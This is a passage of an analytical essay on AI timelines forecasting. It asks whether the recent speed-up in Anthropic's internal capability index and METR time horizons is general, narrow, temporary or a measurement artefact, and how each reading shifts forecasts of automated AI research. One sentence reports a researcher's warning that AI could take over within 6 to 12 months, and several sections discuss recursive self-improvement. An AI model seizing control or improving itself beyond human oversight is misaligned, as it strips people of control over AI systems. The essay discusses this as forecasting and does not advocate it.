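Every refit above uses the same AECI scores, so if the internal tests favour skills that Anthropic targets, all of the refits share that bias. Outsiders cannot run most of the checks on the AECI that can detect such a bias in the public ECI.

| Check | Can outsiders run it on the AECI? |
|---|---|
| Leave out one domain | No, they need separate scores for coding and other fields |
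| Keep the benchmarks fixed | No, they need to know which tests each model took |
| Examine the residuals | No, they need each model's actual and predicted scores on each test |
| Add a second dimension | No, they need the full table of scores |
| Match old and new models | No, they need scores by benchmark for equally capable models |
| Track discrimination | No, they need each test's fitted slope and the date Anthropic added it |
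| Change the curve | No, but METR varied a related assumption and published the range |

METR had access to benchmark scores for internal models, so a future assessment could include some of these checks and report only the resulting ratios. Publishing a ratio calculated without the coding tests would not reveal any test questions or training methods. If that ratio were still close to 1.9, a narrow gain in coding would be a much less likely explanation.

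A single score can hide differences between models on specific tasks. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August document, notes that the unreleased Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. The commentary's guess is that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and did not give it a full range of general skills. If so, its AECI score understates its value for research.

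Model 2 is only one model, and its specialisation seems to have lowered its position on the index, so it does not suggest that targeting inflated the AECI trend. It shows some sign, though, that Anthropic can improve a skill it cares about much faster than the index rises. Specialising in skills that the internal benchmarks cover heavily could have the opposite effect and raise a model's position on the index.

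Anthropic's pretraining loss, which is not part of the index, shows a modest bend. This suggests that reinforcement learning was not the only cause of the acceleration, but it does not show which skills improved.

### What a developer would have to publish

To let outsiders test for a narrow gain or a measurement artefact, a developer could replace the names of its internal benchmarks with codes and keep the questions private. It would need to publish:

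- every model's score on every benchmark in the index, with the benchmark's field and the date the developer began using it, so that outsiders can refit the index without coding or with a fixed set of tests;
- whether staff trained models on similar tasks, or used the benchmark to choose between versions of a model;
- the date each model became available to employees, and its training compute relative to earlier models, to help separate a bigger model from a faster pace;
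- the growth of research compute and research staff before and after the breakpoint, to narrow down how much of the change AI caused;
- results for models from before and after the breakpoint on new tests that an outside organisation writes and keeps private, including work that people have to judge.

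## Carrying the result into a timelines forecast

Until developers publish that much, a forecaster has to allow for several explanations of the speed-up. How much the choice between them affects the forecast depends on the event and how far away it is.

### How far the choice of trend moves the date

Suppose the best AI model has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, and a forecaster wants to know when the horizon will reach 167 hours, a working month. The calculation is

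months = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ start)

The target is 10.4 times the starting value, or about 3.4 doublings. These would take 12 months at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, and 24 months at the original estimate of one every seven months. If the fast pace lasts six more months and then reverts, half of the doublings happen in those six months and the rest take another year, for a total of 18 months. These figures are not predictions, because the formula gives no reason to expect any trend to continue.

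The starting point is also out of date. In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so 16 hours was the limit of the test and is a poor guide to the best model today. If a model really had a 16-hour horizon in May, the best horizon in December would be about 32 hours at the slower pace and 62 hours at the faster one. Kinniment and colleagues have since added much longer tasks, which should make estimates in this range more reliable. The table shows how many months it would take to reach a 167-hour horizon from three starting points.

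| Starting horizon | 3.6 months per doubling | Fast for six months, then seven per doubling | Seven months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| 32 hours | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| 64 hours | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The choice of trend matters less as the target gets closer. Starting from 16 hours, the fastest and slowest trends give dates a year apart, but starting from 64 hours, the dates are five months apart. For a more distant target, such as a working year of 2,000 hours, starting from 16 hours gives dates two years apart.

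A change in the tests can also move the forecast date. When METR (2026) introduced its revised tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while the estimate for the whole period stayed at about 196. With the shorter doubling time, the time horizon would grow from 16 to 167 hours almost four months sooner, without any improvement in the models. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks, so a later revision could move the date again.

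### From a trend to a forecast

A forecaster should begin by defining the event precisely, because "AI can do a month of work" could mean many things. A 50% horizon of one month is weaker than it sounds. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. A model with a month-long horizon might likewise fail some month-long tasks on every attempt.

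METR's human times also come from people who are new to the project, such as contractors or recent hires. An experienced employee may need much less time for the same task. And a thousand separate one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel.

The forecast also depends on which skills the event requires. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A skill with a horizon 100 times shorter than another's is 6.6 doublings behind it, which is two years at the fast pace and almost four at the slow one.

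The forecaster can then assign each explanation a weight and a trend. The example below uses invented weights, a starting horizon of 16 hours, and two events. The first event is a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks that a program can check, and the second is the same rate on month-long work that people have to judge.

| Explanation | Weight | Months to checkable software work | Months to work that people judge |
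|---|---|---|---|
| General acceleration | 30% | 12 | 12 |
| Narrow acceleration | 30% | 12 | 24 |
| Temporary catch-up | 20% | 18 | 18 |
| Measurement artefact | 20% | 24 | 24 |

With these weights, the chance of reaching the target in about a year is 60% for software and 30% for work that people judge. The average waits are 16 and 19 months, but no explanation in the table predicts either one. Keeping a separate date for each explanation also makes the forecast easier to update. If new evidence ruled out an artefact, the forecaster would remove its row and scale up the other weights.

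### When tests run ahead of real work

Models usually do worse at real work than at benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI would expect of an employee. For a forecast, the important question is whether the gap between benchmark performance and real work is growing.

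In the next example, the horizon on tests starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months. The horizon on real work starts at a quarter of that.

| | Start | After one year | After two years | Time to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 16 hours | 128 hours | 1,024 hours | 14 months |
| Real work, constant gap | 4 hours | 32 hours | 256 hours | 22 months |
| Real work, gap doubles every year | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours | 32 months |

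If a fourfold gap between the test and real-work horizons stays constant, both horizons keep doubling every four months, and the real-work horizon reaches each milestone two doublings, or eight months, after the test horizon. If the gap doubles every year, it cancels one of the three doublings that the test horizon gains each year, so the real-work horizon doubles only every six months and the delay keeps growing.

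The size of the gap depends on what the forecaster compares. Naam extrapolates from ECI scores to put the best models' 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. If the 133-fold gap stays constant and horizons double every four months, the delay is 28 months. Naam's 33-fold gap for matched models gives a delay of 20 months.

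Naam also responds to the objection that some of the tasks may be impossible. This could matter a great deal at an 80% success rate, because if one request in five lacks a file that nobody can supply, even an otherwise perfect model succeeds only 80% of the time. Such requests would make the horizon on real work look very short, but they would not necessarily make it grow more slowly.

The last step is to widen the range of dates. ErnestScribbler considered a 2.3-fold error in horizons, which would move the date by about four months at the fast pace and eight at the slow one. The relationship between task length and difficulty may also change. METR's earlier suite ended at about 30 hours, so roughly two and a half of the 3.4 doublings between 16 and 167 hours are beyond its longest tasks.

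Cotra's January 2026 forecast shows how easily a range can be too narrow. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because the trend might have sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. But a doubling time of 3.6 months would have led to about 45 hours, above the 80th percentile. By March, after the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra considered the software forecasts much too conservative. A range should at least include the result of each trend the forecaster takes seriously.

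### Why a narrow gain might be enough

In the calculations so far, a narrow acceleration implies later dates for everything except the targeted skills. The main objection is that AI research depends heavily on coding and mathematics, so models that become good enough at those could speed up the research that improves all their other skills.

Suppose the horizon for an untargeted skill doubles every seven months. At that pace, it would take 24 months to grow from 16 to 167 hours. If automated research doubles the pace after one year, the remaining 12 months of progress take six. The horizon then reaches 167 hours after 18 months, even though it grew at the old pace for the first year.

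In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes this argument from recent progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Toby Ord objects that there is little evidence that models can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that the system solved the problem without those abilities.

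Patel thinks the missing ability matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept can be worth more than a long list of solved problems. AI companies mainly want methods that produce better models, whether or not anyone can explain why they work. A system that tests thousands of well-defined ideas could therefore be more valuable to them than to mathematicians.

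Some past advances in AI support the claim that the benefits would spread. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) points out that researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation. Researchers first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems. Both methods turned out to be useful in many other fields.

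A critic, Cindy Wu, replies that choosing a metric is most of the work, because researchers have to turn vague goals into scores that models cannot exploit. Patel suggests several such scores, including pretraining loss and the time a model needs to master an unfamiliar video game. Pretraining loss is risky to use alone, because GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss. A research system that ranked ideas only by loss would have scored the methods that produced o3 as almost worthless.

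Patel also argues that AI researchers can improve training data without expertise in other fields, since public pretraining datasets improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text. This is a good reason to expect automated progress in pretraining. The argument is weaker for later training, where developers pay lawyers and other specialists to write and grade tasks.

Automated research also needs judgment about which experiments are worth running, and the evidence on whether models have it is mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 did well on TasteVal, but METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, whom Newsroom America quotes on METR's results, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

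Even good ideas take time and hardware to test. Patel imagines that automated research could fit the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which took about six years, into one year. Under the software progress formula Tadepalli used, making progress six times as fast with fixed compute would require about 26 times as much labour. AI might supply that much labour, but a company short of hardware would get far less than a 26-fold speed-up from it.

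### How forecasters have used the evidence

One argument from early 2026 was that the fast growth of METR's time horizon was a temporary catch-up. The doubling time would return to seven months once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' compute, probably in late 2026 or 2027. Even then, two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave models with horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied, equal to two extra years of progress at the old pace.

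The slowdown has not appeared so far. METR's November update found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, and neither the public ECI nor METR's index shows a break in early 2026. The reasoning about reinforcement learning could still be correct, because faster progress in pretraining may have made up for some of the lost growth. The tenfold lead exists only in the targeted skills if the acceleration was narrow. If the acceleration was an artefact, there was never a lead, and forecasts that assume one are about two years too early.

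METR then estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, which moved many forecasts in the other direction. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions that range from scepticism to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's warning that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. The group's forecasts have since moved in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised this to about 75%.

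In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) predicted an earlier date for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Among other changes, he shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to four and lowered the required 80% horizon from three years of work to one.

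A rough calculation suggests that the shorter doubling time matters more than the lower requirement. With a plain exponential trend and an 80% horizon that starts at one hour, the shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 19 months, and the lower requirement brings it forward by another six. The group's real model is more complicated, but the example shows how strongly a distant date depends on the doubling time. If the fast trend was an artefact, the larger of the two changes to the forecast would no longer be justified.

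By August the group had become less comfortable with time horizons and had begun to prefer estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) pointed out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon would be long enough for an automated coder, or whether any would be.

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast dates again. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

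| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Extend research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of progress |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 | Employees' own estimates |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | The share of research tasks at each level |
| Extend the extra speed-up per ECI point | July or December 2027 | The ECI and assumptions about past automation |
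| Keep only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | AI making progress 1.7 times as fast |

METR's report was the group's most important source, and the February date is especially sensitive to it. If Anthropic's pace had risen by a factor of 1.3 and AI had caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.23 times as fast. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 range that Greenblatt had expected for this year, according to Mowshowitz. If the increase was mostly an artefact, the factor would be closer to 1, and simulations matching that lower factor would reach the milestone much later.

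The two methods based on staff reports and automation levels do not use a capability index, so an artefact in the AECI would not affect them directly, but they have other problems. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. A straight line through those figures reaches 90% in late 2027, and a logistic curve in February 2027. The forecast depends on which curve is used and on what Anthropic counts as leading.

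If the acceleration is narrow, the group's milestone of automating AI research could still come early, because well-defined tasks make up a large part of an AI researcher's work. Its other milestone, automating all white-collar work, also requires the skills that developers target least, so it would come later than forecast unless automated research soon improved those skills.

Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to match or exceed the best experts in every field by 2030.

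A narrow acceleration would change Patel's forecast very little, because Patel already assumes that AI research will improve before most other work. If the acceleration in the indices were a statistical artefact, the forecast would lose some of its support, including METR's estimate for Anthropic, but an AI proof of an open mathematical problem would still be evidence for it. The forecast would be weakened more if AI systems kept improving at measurable research tasks while the models they helped to build got no better at other work.

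In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion before 2029 will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Their main disagreement is about whether better AI can keep accelerating AI research when the supply of compute and real-world data is roughly fixed. If the first round of automation doubles the efficiency of AI software, and each later round adds half as many doublings as the one before, the total never exceeds two doublings. If each round instead adds more doublings than the last, progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that the feedback would continue for long.

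A narrow acceleration fits Erdil's forecast well, since models could become excellent at checkable research while other work remained hard to automate. If the measured acceleration is an artefact, the case for an early explosion is even weaker. Even a general acceleration would not refute Erdil's forecast if it came from more compute and data rather than from AI improving itself.

A slow time-horizon trend, rather than a fast one, cannot explain a median forecast for full automation as late as 2040. Even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would double 24 times in the 14 years from 2026, growing from 16 hours to more than 100,000 years of human work. Someone who accepts that trend and still expects full automation only in 2040 must believe that AI could succeed at long, well-specified tasks and still be unable to do much of people's work.
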